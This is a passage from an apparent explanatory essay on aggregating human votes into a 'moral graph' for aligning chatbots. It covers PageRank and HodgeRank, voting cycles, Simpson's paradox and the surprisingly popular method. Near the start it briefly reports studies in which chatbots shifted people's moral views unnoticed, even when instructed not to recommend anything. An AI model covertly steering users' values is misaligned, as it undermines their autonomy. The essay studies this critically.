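Some of this movement might have happened anyway. Unusually low ratings tend to rise the next time someone answers, and unusually high ones tend to fall. This wouldn't show in the third row, which combines low and high ratings, because their movements cancel out. A fairer comparison would split the neutral cases by starting rating too. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

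If they are right, a change of view can last two weeks even though nobody chose its direction on the merits. The chatbot's arguments would reliably improve people's judgment only if the wiser answer were usually nearer the middle of the scale. Participants also found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence. Stability is therefore not enough to show that a view is wise, and the return to old views after Dallas raises doubts about whether stability is even necessary.

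The researchers contrast their result with earlier work in which people's conformity to others wore off within about three days. A retest after two weeks might therefore identify raters who had gone along with the crowd, but not those a chatbot had persuaded.

A chatbot can also briefly influence people without trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed AI-generated list of considerations. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to support the participant's reasoning without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

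On a standard values questionnaire, participants who had talked with a chatbot gave more priority to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone worked through without a chatbot.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because one measured verdicts on particular acts and the other general priorities. But in the moral graph trial, raters judged the stories only minutes after GPT-4 had interviewed them about their values. If the interview temporarily changed which values seemed important to them, their votes could reflect priorities they no longer held a few hours later.

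### A follow-up for the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues do not report retesting their raters' votes. Researchers could ask the same people about the same transitions at least a month later, since the persuasive chatbot's influence lasted two weeks. They should not repeat the interview, and they should change the story's names and incidental details so that raters are less likely to remember their first answer.

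Half the raters would answer again without reading a new argument. The other half would first read the best available case for the value they had rejected, written by people who live by it. Someone who had approved the move from discipline to curiosity would read the case for discipline, and someone who had not would read the case for curiosity. The invented figures below show how many raters in each group repeat their first answer.

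| First answer about the move to curiosity | No new argument | Case for the rejected value |
|---|---|---|
| The person became wiser | 85% | 75% |
| The person did not become wiser | 85% | 50% |

The comparison has to be between raters in the same row, who gave the same first answer. That answer determines which argument a rater reads, as it did in the chatbot experiment, and raters who share it should be equally likely to waver for reasons other than the argument.

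In this example, the case for discipline changes the minds of 10% of curiosity's supporters, and the case for curiosity changes the minds of 35% of the other raters. Both figures exclude raters who would have wavered anyway. If 60% of raters approved the move at first, support would slip to 57% on a plain retest but rise to 65% after everyone had read the opposing argument. If each argument had changed the minds of 35% of its readers, support would have ended at 50%, and raters would seem to have gone along with whatever they read last.

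Detecting the smaller difference, between 85% and 75%, takes about 250 votes in each cell, or 1,000 altogether if researchers pool many pairs of values. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 356 of 461 people returned after a week. At that rate, a trial with 500 people judging three stories each would yield about 1,160 second votes. More people would drop out over a longer gap, and those who came back might be more conscientious than those who didn't.

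Raters should also explain any change of answer, and a third round could check whether the change lasts. Their explanations won't reveal everything that influenced them, but they could help distinguish a parent who has since tried being curious with her own child from one who can't remember why she said yes.

Other raters could discuss the transition before answering again. Researchers would randomly assign them to groups of about ten, so that some groups started with a majority for the move to curiosity and others with a majority against it. If members mostly moved towards their own group's initial majority, the discussion would have amplified a majority that arose by chance. If groups that started on opposite sides reached the same answer, following the local majority couldn't explain their agreement.

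## Turning pairwise votes into a ranking, and what cycles mean

Before a moral graph can guide a chatbot, the developer has to combine raters' votes on individual transitions into a ranking of values. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank to find the winning values in each context.

### How PageRank scores a value

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) introduced PageRank as a way to rate web pages by the links between them, and compared it to a person surfing the web at random. In a moral graph, the surfer moves along arrows from each value to a wiser one. At each step, the surfer follows an arrow out of the current value with probability 0.85 (the usual damping factor) and otherwise jumps to any value at random. If the current value has no outgoing arrow, the surfer always jumps. A value's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

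Take a graph with three values. Ten people say that B is wiser than A, three say that C is wiser than B, and nobody compares A with C. A vote count puts B first with ten votes, against three for C and none for A. The PageRank scores a, b and c have to satisfy these equations:

a = 0.05 + 0.85 × c/3

b = 0.05 + 0.85 × c/3 + 0.85 × a

c = 0.05 + 0.85 × c/3 + 0.85 × b

The 0.05 is each value's one-third share of the 15% random jumps. C has no outgoing arrow, so its weight spreads evenly over all three values. The rest of A's weight goes to B, and the rest of B's goes to C. The scores must add up to 1, which gives about 0.18 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.47 for C, so C ranks first.

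A value that only a minority prefers can therefore rise in the ranking. The three people who preferred C may have raised a child like the one in the scenario, while the other ten may never have thought of C. The Meaning Alignment Institute argued for this in its August 2023 design document. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgment on the subject, so her vote can also count for Carla's value. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following up the referrals, instead of holding a worldwide vote on the candidates.

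But the same arithmetic lets an arrow with few votes decide the result, because the equations don't use the vote counts of ten and three. Even a version of PageRank that weights arrows by votes would give the same scores here, since a value with only one outgoing arrow sends all its weight along it, however many people voted for it. Lowering the damping factor doesn't help either, since C beats B at any setting above zero.

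Suppose five people judged the move from B to C and three of them approved. If one of the three changes her mind, the edge disappears, C drops from 0.47 to 0.26, and B wins with 0.48. If each rater had a 14% chance of changing her answer, as on the hard questions in the kidney study, the edge would have about a 28% chance of losing its majority on a retest. If it did, the chatbot would learn a different value, even though all ten people who compared A with B had kept their answers.

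The argument about Alice also assumes that the people who prefer C to B hold B and know it well, as Betty does. But in the trial, raters could judge a move away from a value they had never held. A simple check is to ask people who approved the move from A to B whether C is wiser than A. If they approve that move much less often than other raters approve the move from B to C, the method shouldn't carry their votes so far up the chain. The Meaning Alignment Institute had planned an adjustable limit on how far up a chain the method would go, because people may not accept a value that few of them voted for.

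### The rise of Informed Autonomy

The trial includes one example of a value rising in this way. For the abortion scenario, Klingefjord and colleagues counted people who had had or considered an abortion as having relevant experience. Their 60 conversations led to 20 different values cards. The most common was Informed Autonomy, which came from 22% of the conversations, or about 13 people. As the researchers added edges from more participants, this card rose under PageRank but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. They see this as some evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance.

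This is one value in one scenario, and it isn't obscure. Thirteen of the 60 people voiced it, more than twice the trial's average of about six per card. A card voiced by only one person would better test whether PageRank can find an insight that most people miss.

Religious Adherence lost to Faith-anchored Personal Growth. It was probably among the other 19 cards, since the woman who contributed it said she would once have had an abortion. People with the same experience can draw opposite conclusions from it, so following the most common card among them means taking a vote within the group.

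The result also depends on the software, which chose the moves raters would see. A card can rise only if the software proposes moves towards it. A fairer test would follow all 20 cards, along with the other cards from the abortion scenario. Researchers could then shuffle the "relevant experience" label many times among cards with similar numbers of authors. If experience helps a card to rise, the original 20 should rise further than nearly all of the shuffled sets.

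### How consistent people produce a cycle

PageRank works best when the arrows don't form a cycle. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority votes can form one, according to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014). Here is his paradox with three imaginary parents, each with a consistent ranking.

| Parent | Wisest | Next | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Curiosity | Discipline | Family harmony |
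| Eli | Discipline | Family harmony | Curiosity |
| Frank | Family harmony | Curiosity | Discipline |

Dana and Frank put curiosity above discipline, Dana and Eli put discipline above family harmony, and Eli and Frank put family harmony above curiosity. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and together they form a cycle.

A better voting rule won't remove the problem altogether. If a rule respects unanimous judgments, compares any two options without regard to the others, and lets no single person dictate the result, it will produce a cycle for some set of consistent voters. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's impossibility theorem, a central result in voting theory, as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox in this sense.

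One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that this can happen to anyone who judges by several criteria. A mother might prefer curiosity to discipline because it is kinder, harmony to curiosity because it is easier to live with, and discipline to harmony because it gets the homework done. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) cite several experiments that report individual cycles, but also work that disputes how common they are.

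A cycle in a moral graph could have either origin, because different raters may have judged each of its edges. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2025) shows that sources can agree about everything they have both seen and still have no common ranking. If Dana had compared only curiosity with discipline, Eli only discipline with harmony, and Frank only harmony with curiosity, the cycle would still be there even though none of them had contradicted another.

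The trial's format could have distinguished the two origins of cycles, since three stories per person are just enough to cover all three pairs in a triangle. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gives circular answers a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. If individual raters give circular answers far less often than that and the crowd still produces a cycle, the likely cause is disagreement between people.

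Cycles seem to be rare in politics. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found a cyclical majority in only one. Cycles can be much more common in rankings of other things. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), one option beat every other in 86% of the collected elections, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. In another 28% of the city elections, some city tied at least once but never lost. In the remaining 35% or so, every city lost to some other city, which requires a cycle. Parties often line up from left to right, which helps to prevent cycles, but parenting values have no such obvious order.

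### What happens when contexts are pooled

Every edge in a moral graph belongs to a context, and ignoring the contexts can create a cycle that no rater would recognise. Raters might prefer curiosity to discipline when a child is bored, harmony to curiosity when the family is quarrelling, and discipline to harmony the night before an exam. These judgments are compatible, but a graph that left out the contexts would contain a cycle.

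Pooling can also hide conflicts. If 16 of 20 raters prefer curiosity for a bored child, and 4 of 5 prefer discipline before an exam, the pooled vote is 17 to 8 for curiosity. The edge looks solid, but it no longer shows that most raters asked about the exam preferred discipline.

Comparisons of approval rates can go wrong in yet another way, as these invented figures show.

| Context | Moves to curiosity approved | Moves to discipline approved |
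|---|---|---|
| The child is bored | 9 of 10 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| The exam is tomorrow | 16 of 40 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Both together | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Curiosity does better in each context and worse overall, because raters saw most of its stories in the context where they approved less of everything. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can mislead anyone who ranks values by votes per showing, as the trial's software did when it chose which cards to display. The paradox can't reverse a majority on a single move, because a move that wins in every context also wins when the votes are added up.

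In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) find a version of the paradox in moral reasoning. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital. One room holds scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the other holds an unconscious patient. The robot consults two ethical theories, and both score saving the insulin higher, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3.

The robot first gives the two theories weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then adjusts them for each room according to how far it can trust each theory there. In the insulin room, both theories depend on the same shaky forecast, so the weights don't change and the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. In the patient's room, the second theory has a simple rule about saving lives that needs no forecast, so its weight rises to about 0.87 and the score is about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though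 the insulin scores higher under both theories.

Szabo and Modgil accept this result and think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. One could object that if both theories prefer the insulin, the robot has no reason to save the patient, whichever is right. For a moral graph, the example shows the risk of adding up scores that carry different weights in different places.

Pooling can also happen later, when a developer trains a model. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest, as one option, turning the graph into pairs of better and worse replies and training a reward model on them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a standard method of learning from comparisons lacks the context behind each one, it ranks options by Borda count, which is equivalent to how often an option beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank curiosity first, discipline second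 and harmony third, while 40% rank discipline first, harmony second and curiosity third. Curiosity beats each rival 60% of the time. Discipline beats curiosity only 40% of the time but always beats harmony, so its average is 70% and it wins. If harmony were not on the list, curiosity would win, because most raters prefer it to discipline.

Ranking values separately in each context, as Klingefjord and colleagues do, avoids much of this. But it divides 100 edges among many small graphs, so PageRank has shorter chains to follow. It also relies on a language model to write sensible context labels, and a label like "When motivation is an issue" covers both a bored child and one with an exam tomorrow.

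### Separating the ranking from the circular part

Votes can be more or less close to a consistent ranking, even though any three edges either form a cycle or don't. Jiang and colleagues developed HodgeRank, a method that measures how close the votes are. It finds scores whose differences match the margins in the pairwise comparisons as closely as possible. Subtracting those differences from the margins leaves only cycles.

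Margins add up in a consistent ranking. If B beats A by 30 percentage points and C beats B by 10, C should beat A by 40. The votes in the invented example below don't quite fit that pattern. A minus sign means the value named first lost.

| Comparison | Margin in the votes | Consistent part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | +50 | +30 | +20 |
| C over B | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| A over C | −20 | −40 | +20 |

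Going round the loop, the margins add up to 50 + 30 − 20 = 60, whereas a consistent ranking would give zero. If each comparison has the same number of votes, HodgeRank gives each margin a circular part of 20, a third of the total. The rest puts B 30 points above A and C 40 above A. The squares of the circular parts add up to 1,200 and the squares of the original margins to 3,800, so by this measure about 32% of the voting is circular.

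These votes contain no cycle, since C beats both A and B, and B beats A. Singh and Davidov stress that votes can have a circular part and still give a clear order. If A had instead beaten C by 10 points, the votes would have formed a cycle, their circular share would have been 77%, and B and C would have tied in the consistent part. In Condorcet's example the votes are entirely circular, so all three values tie.

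Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the circular part alongside any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". They also separate small loops from large ones. When most of the inconsistency is in triangles, the order of close neighbours is unreliable but the broad order holds. For example, the 4th item can be trusted to belong above the 60th even though the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th can't be trusted. This is less reassuring for a moral graph than for a search engine, because the moral graph's software compares only similar values and the developer wants to know which of them is best.

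HodgeRank has limitations too. It would also put C first in the PageRank example, because its scores can match every margin exactly in a chain with no loop, however few people voted. Sargsyan adds that an overall measure of inconsistency shows that a conflict exists but not which people it divides. His alternative keeps the sources separate and marks each pair of sources that disagree about something both ranked. A moral graph project could do something similar only if it kept each rater's votes, not just the totals.

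### Does one small cycle show coherence?

Klingefjord and colleagues describe their graph as coherent and mention that it had only one small cycle. They don't say how many cycles chance would have produced, so the rough estimate below is not theirs.

Among 85 values there are 98,770 possible triples and 3,570 possible pairs. If 100 edges fall on those pairs at random, any given pair has an edge with probability 100/3,570. A triple needs three edges to form a triangle, and a quarter of triangles with random directions are circular. The expected number of three-value cycles is therefore

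98,770 × (100/3,570)³ × 1/4 ≈ 0.54.

The same reasoning gives about 0.47 cycles of four values. So a graph with random arrows would contain about one small cycle, which matches the trial's result.

Few cycles are possible because the graph has few loops. If the graph is connected, 84 of its 100 edges are enough to join all 85 values, and those 84 can't form a cycle whichever way they point. Only the other 16 edges close loops.

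But real edges cluster, because the software compared only values that seemed related. The number of cycles expected by chance therefore depends on the size of the clusters. Suppose the 85 values formed 17 groups of five, with all 100 edges inside the groups. Random arrows would then produce between eight and nine three-value cycles on average, and finding only one would be good evidence that raters were consistent.

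A researcher could test this with the data and code that the Meaning Alignment Institute released with its October 2023 report. They could keep every edge in place, choose each edge's direction by coin flip, count the cycles, and repeat this 10,000 times. If nearly all the random graphs have more cycles than the real one, the real graph's directions are more consistent than chance. The researcher should treat contexts the same way when counting cycles in the real and random graphs, because three edges from the same context are much rarer than three edges from anywhere.

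It would also have to restore any edges the team removed. According to the October report, the team did not add edges that would create loops. A graph built under that rule has few cycles whatever the raters think. The 2024 paper does report a cycle, but the researchers ignored its edges when they ranked the values, so they may have applied the rule at a different stage.

Even a graph that passed this test might have nothing to do with wisdom. Raters would produce no cycles if they all chose between values by the same score, such as popularity or the length of the title. Raters who habitually said yes would have produced cycles only where GPT-4's own output was inconsistent.

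A lack of cycles also doesn't show that a small sample represents the public's views. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* draws samples from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States. Cycles are rare in these data, but the study treats whether a sample's majority matches the population's as a separate question.

### Noise, power or plural values

How a developer should respond to a cycle depends on its cause, which may just be noise. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that in a standard model of random voters, cycles become more likely when every comparison is nearly tied. A moral graph with about a dozen votes per edge probably has many near-ties. Collecting more votes on the same three edges would test whether noise is the cause, because a cycle due to noise should tend to disappear.

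If a cycle is noise, the win with the smallest margin is the most likely mistake. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) describes a rule that discards only that win from each cycle. If B beats A by 50 points, C beats B by 30 and A beats C by 10, this rule drops the last result and ranks C above B above A. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored all the wins in their cycle, which in this example would also discard the two clearer results.

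In an August 2023 document, the Meaning Alignment Institute predicted that cycles would appear when groups vote for what protects their own interests instead of what is wise. It recommended that edges in and around such a cycle be "aggressively unwound" and that some other procedure settle the dispute. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest voting, or separate models for the different sides.

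Cycles are a poor sign of this problem, though. Imagine two groups, each of which votes as a bloc with its own consistent ranking. If everyone votes on every pair, the larger group wins every comparison and the graph has no cycle. The institute wanted its process to resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities", but a united majority could do this without creating a cycle. A cycle needs at least three factions, or different mixtures of people voting on different edges. Comparing each group's votes directly would be more informative, because it would reveal a power struggle whether or not there was a cycle.

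Plural values could also explain the cycle. Kindness, a peaceful home and finished homework may all matter, with no common scale for weighing them. If so, individuals who judge all three pairs should give circular answers themselves, and collecting more votes shouldn't make the cycle disappear.

Some philosophers go further and deny that "better than" has to be transitive. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued this with long series of experiences. The first experience is a year of agony, and each later one is slightly milder but lasts far longer. Most people would say that each is worse than the one before. The series ends with an extremely long period of very mild discomfort, which many people would not consider worse than the year of agony. If Rachels and Temkin are right, some cycles contain no mistake, but most philosophers reject this conclusion and think that one of the comparisons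 along the way must be mistaken.

"Wiser" might allow cycles even if "better" does not. Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a new value is wiser if it makes the old one unnecessary. A father may no longer need discipline once he encourages his son's curiosity. Later he may decide that keeping the peace at home covers everything he wanted from curiosity, and stop encouraging it. But his son had been doing his homework out of curiosity, so the father may find that he needs discipline again. Each change made the previous value unnecessary, but the last one returned him to discipline.

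## Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

PageRank can lift a value that few people chose, but it follows only arrows that a majority of raters supported. If only four raters in ten see why curiosity is wiser than discipline, a majority rule won't draw that arrow, and no ranking method can use it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way for a minority to win such a vote. They ask people to give their answer and predict what percentage of others will give the same answer. The winner is the surprisingly popular answer, whose actual share of the votes is higher than its average predicted share.

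The method relies on the fact that people who know something unusual often know that it is unusual. Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg can guess that others will get it wrong, whereas those who say Philadelphia have little reason to expect disagreement. When Prelec and colleagues asked 33 people at MIT whether Philadelphia is the capital, those who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, and those who said no expected to be in the minority.

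### The Philadelphia question

Prelec and colleagues explain the method with an idealised model of this question. Everyone starts with the same background knowledge, for example that Philadelphia is a large and historic city, and this makes "yes" a 7 to 5 favourite. Each person then receives some private evidence and votes for whichever answer now seems more likely. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 people would vote yes, but because it isn't, only two thirds do. Everyone knows both figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital.

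By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a yes voter's probability that "yes" is correct is

(7/12 × 20/21) ÷ (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

To predict the yes vote, she averages the two possible figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7.

A no voter is 5/6 sure that the answer is no, so his prediction is lower:

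1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7.

Since two thirds of people vote yes, the average predicted share for "yes" is

2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or about 81%.

Only 67% actually vote yes. "No" gets 33% of the votes against a prediction of 19%, so it is surprisingly popular and wins.

### Why votes and confidence are not enough

A more familiar remedy is to ask people how sure they are. Prelec and colleagues built a second model to show why this can't work in general. It uses the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which most people correctly answer yes.

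| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Odds from background knowledge | 7 to 5 for yes | 2 to 1 for no |
| Yes votes if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes votes if "no" is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
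| Average predicted share for "yes" | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical in the two models, but the correct answers differ, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer in both and get one wrong. Weighting each vote by confidence gives "yes" both times, and siding with the more confident group gives "no" both times. Only the predictions distinguish the two models. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that any of the possible answers could be correct even given an unlimited number of perfectly calculated confidence ratings.

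### What the guarantee assumes

Prelec and colleagues also prove that, for a question with two possible answers, the surprisingly popular answer is always correct under certain conditions. Let *h* be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and *l* the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. Someone who gives the correct answer a probability of *q* predicts that its share will be qh + (1 − q)l. Her prediction is too low by

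h − [qh + (1 − q)l] = (1 − q)(h − l).

This is positive for everyone who isn't certain of the correct answer, if *h* is larger than *l*. The average prediction is then too low, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted.

The proof assumes that people share background knowledge, know how the vote would go in each situation, reason by Bayes' rule and report honestly. It also requires a very large sample in which each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the truth.

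The condition that *h* exceeds *l* means more people choose an answer when it is true than when it is false. This holds if people vote for whichever answer their evidence favours, and it is a much weaker requirement than most people being right. But if a vivid story about curiosity would win the same number of votes whether or not curiosity was wiser, then *h* equals *l*, and the predictions can't help identify the wiser value.

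Real respondents will fall short of these ideals, though some departures do little harm. If people consider only the situation they think more likely, yes voters in the Philadelphia model predict that 20/21 of people will vote "yes", and no voters predict 2/3. The average predicted share rises to 86%, and "no" still wins. People who find the prediction too hard and just write 50% pull the result towards the majority's answer. If half of each group did this in the Philadelphia model, the average predicted share would fall to about 65%, below the 67% who actually vote "yes", so "yes" would win.

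People can also cheat by lying about their predictions. A rater who wants curiosity to win can claim that hardly anyone will choose it, which makes its actual share look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule designed to reward honest answers.

Even under ideal conditions, the method finds only the answer that best fits the crowd's combined evidence. It also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which not everyone accepts for moral questions.

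### Capitals, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no items across seven studies. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. These items included 80 photographs of skin lesions, which 25 dermatologists classified as benign or malignant.

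The biggest gain was on state capitals, where errors fell by 48%. Every item named a state's most populous city and asked whether it was the capital, which makes it easy to mistake a large city such as Philadelphia for the capital. An ordinary quiz would probably have fewer mistaken majorities for the method to correct. *When are Experts Wiser than the Crowd?* (2017), a student thesis, tested an earlier version of the method and found that it did about as well as the group's own answer on state capitals, and worse on a task based on guessing the number of beans in a jar.

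On 80 general knowledge questions, errors fell by only 14%, even though Prelec and colleagues had picked the questions so that the majority in a pilot was wrong on about half of them. The improvement seems to have been small because people predicted nearly even splits. For 81% of the questions, the average predicted share was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When people expect an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the popular one. Raters judging a story about a stranger's values may have just as little idea of what others will say.

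The art-price study is the clearest example of the error the method corrects. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and twenty MIT graduate students judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it was above that price, but a majority of the professionals said so only 10% of the time.

Each voter had a good reason to guess low, because expensive art is rare. But a vote counts that shared knowledge again for every person who has it. People also expect few "high" votes, so the share of "high" votes can exceed the prediction even when only a small minority vote that way. In effect, the method lowered the threshold for a "high" verdict from 50% of the votes to about 25%. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* describes the same problem with numerical estimates, where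 a simple average gives too much weight to information that everyone shares.

In an interview for Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec described crowds as having some evidence that is widely known, such as a popular parenting book, and some that is concentrated in small groups. He contrasted this with the usual view, in which individual errors are random noise that cancels out.

### Predicting games and elections

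People can look up a state capital, so the method would be more useful for questions that nobody can answer yet. Its results on those questions are much weaker.

The first forecasting test covered all 256 regular-season games of the US National Football League (NFL) in 2017–18. It originally appeared to favour the method slightly, with 174 correct predictions. Lee, Danileiko and Vi later found a coding error and lowered the figure to 170 in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*. That is just below the 172.5 for choosing the team most participants favoured (ties counted as half). These figures cover only participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, a group the researchers chose to focus on after looking at the data.

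Two games show how a small difference between actual and predicted popularity can determine the method's choice. Before the Seattle Seahawks played the Philadelphia Eagles, 42% of these participants picked the Seahawks, while the average prediction was that 34% would. The method chose the Seahawks, and they won. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% picked the Browns, while the average prediction was 20%. The method chose the Browns even though nearly four fifths of the group had picked the Steelers, and the Steelers won.

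*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three further studies, all preregistered. They also tested participants' knowledge instead of relying only on self-reports. The table shows the percentage of outcomes each method predicted correctly.

| Forecasts | Forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
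| 216 NFL games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 NFL games | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 professional basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method helped people who demonstrably knew the subject, but only by two to seven extra correct predictions per study. It didn't reliably help anyone else, and among people who only thought they were experts, it did worse than the majority answer. FiveThirtyEight, a website that makes statistical forecasts, beat it in all three studies. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

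One likely reason is that nobody knows who will win a football game the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. An unusual pick may reflect loyalty or a hunch, and the method can't separate these from private knowledge. Raters in a moral graph resemble the self-described experts more than the tested ones, because there is no agreed test of moral knowledge.

### Using probabilities instead of votes

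A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how sure people are, but some refinements do. In *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022), Wilkening, Martinie and Howe ask people for the probability that an answer is correct and for the average probability they think others will give. An answer wins if its average probability is higher than people predicted. Unlike the original method, this version should always give more weight to people with more informative private evidence, and it outperformed the original on 500 problems. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (2020), the same researchers had already used predictions about others to look for experts without a track record.

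In the Philadelphia model, yes voters give "yes" a probability of 67% and no voters give it 17%, which averages 50% across the crowd. Yes voters expect that average to be about 60%, and no voters expect about 52%, so the crowd's mean prediction is 57%. The actual average is lower than predicted, so the method again chooses "no".

With three or more possible answers, more than one can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues have a separate formula for that case, but it also assumes that people who vote for an answer are surer of it than people who vote for something else. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) offer an alternative that calculates what the average probability would be if each answer were true, then picks the answer whose calculated average is closest to the actual one.

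These figures come from the differences between people. In the Philadelphia model, going from a no voter to a yes voter raises the probability of "yes" by 50 points and the expected average by about 7. Extending this relationship in both directions gives an expected average of 64% for someone certain of "yes" and 50% for someone certain of "no". The actual average is 50%, so the answer is no. The procedure tolerates some bias in people's expectations. In this example, it still works if the average errors for the two possible answers add up to less than the 14 points between 50% and 64%.

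The April 2026 version of the paper reports an experiment in which 199 people in Singapore estimated the prices of 20 pieces of digital art. Each person assigned probabilities to four price ranges for 10 of the pieces. The new procedure was off by 1.25 ranges on average, while choosing the range with the highest average probability was off by 1.50. Neither method beat random guessing, which would have been off by about 1.2 ranges. When Chen and colleagues tried the original surprisingly popular method on a simpler choice between low and high prices, they couldn't statistically distinguish the actual and predicted shares for 16 of the 20 pieces.

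### From single questions to rankings

A moral graph needs an order among many values, which makes the original method impractical. Four values can be ordered in 24 ways, and raters would have to predict what percentage of people will choose each order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by deciding the order of each pair separately, as a moral graph already does.

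Researchers asked 720 people to rank sets of four countries by population, films by box-office takings, or paintings by auction price. Some participants ranked all four items and also predicted the most common ranking. Their rankings and their predictions were both about as accurate as random guesses. Combining the two gave a much more accurate order, and for this group the method beat all six ordinary voting rules the researchers tried.

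Because participants predicted an order and not percentages, Hosseini and colleagues had to convert the order into percentages. They tuned the conversion on 15 questions whose answers they knew. Nobody could tune it that way for moral questions, but a moral graph project could ask raters for a percentage directly, since each rater needs to give only one per pair.

Deciding pairs separately can also produce cycles, so a project that used this method would still need a rule for them.

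*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) presents a larger dataset of 12,384 responses from 1,152 people on the same three subjects. A ranking scores 1 if it matches the true order perfectly and −1 if it reverses it. In the most favourable condition, people saw five items, picked three and predicted how everyone would rank all five. A standard rule based on head-to-head wins scored 0.08 using the votes alone and 0.85 with the predictions. The predictions helped much less when people named only their own top choice and the one they thought would be most common. With one of the three voting rules, adding the predictions made the result slightly worse (0.38 instead of 0.41 for sets of four).

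The dataset includes 720 people who ranked sets of four, which matches the 2021 study, so the two sets of results are probably not independent. The researchers also assume that every question has a single true order, which fits population figures better than it fits values.

### Deciding one edge

Suppose 15 raters make a forced choice between the two opposite stories. Six choose the move to curiosity and nine choose the move to discipline. All 15 also estimate what percentage of raters will choose curiosity. The six who chose it estimate 25% on average, and the nine who didn't estimate 20%. The average predicted share for curiosity is

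0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 20% = 22%.

Curiosity actually got 40%, so the arrow points to curiosity, even though a majority chose discipline.

The formula that Hosseini and colleagues use for rankings gives the same verdict. It multiplies each side's votes by a factor that grows with how outnumbered that side expects to be. Curiosity's supporters expect 75% of raters to disagree with them, and discipline's supporters expect 20% to disagree:

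curiosity: 0.4 × (1 + 75/20) = 1.9

discipline: 0.6 × (1 + 20/75) = 0.76.

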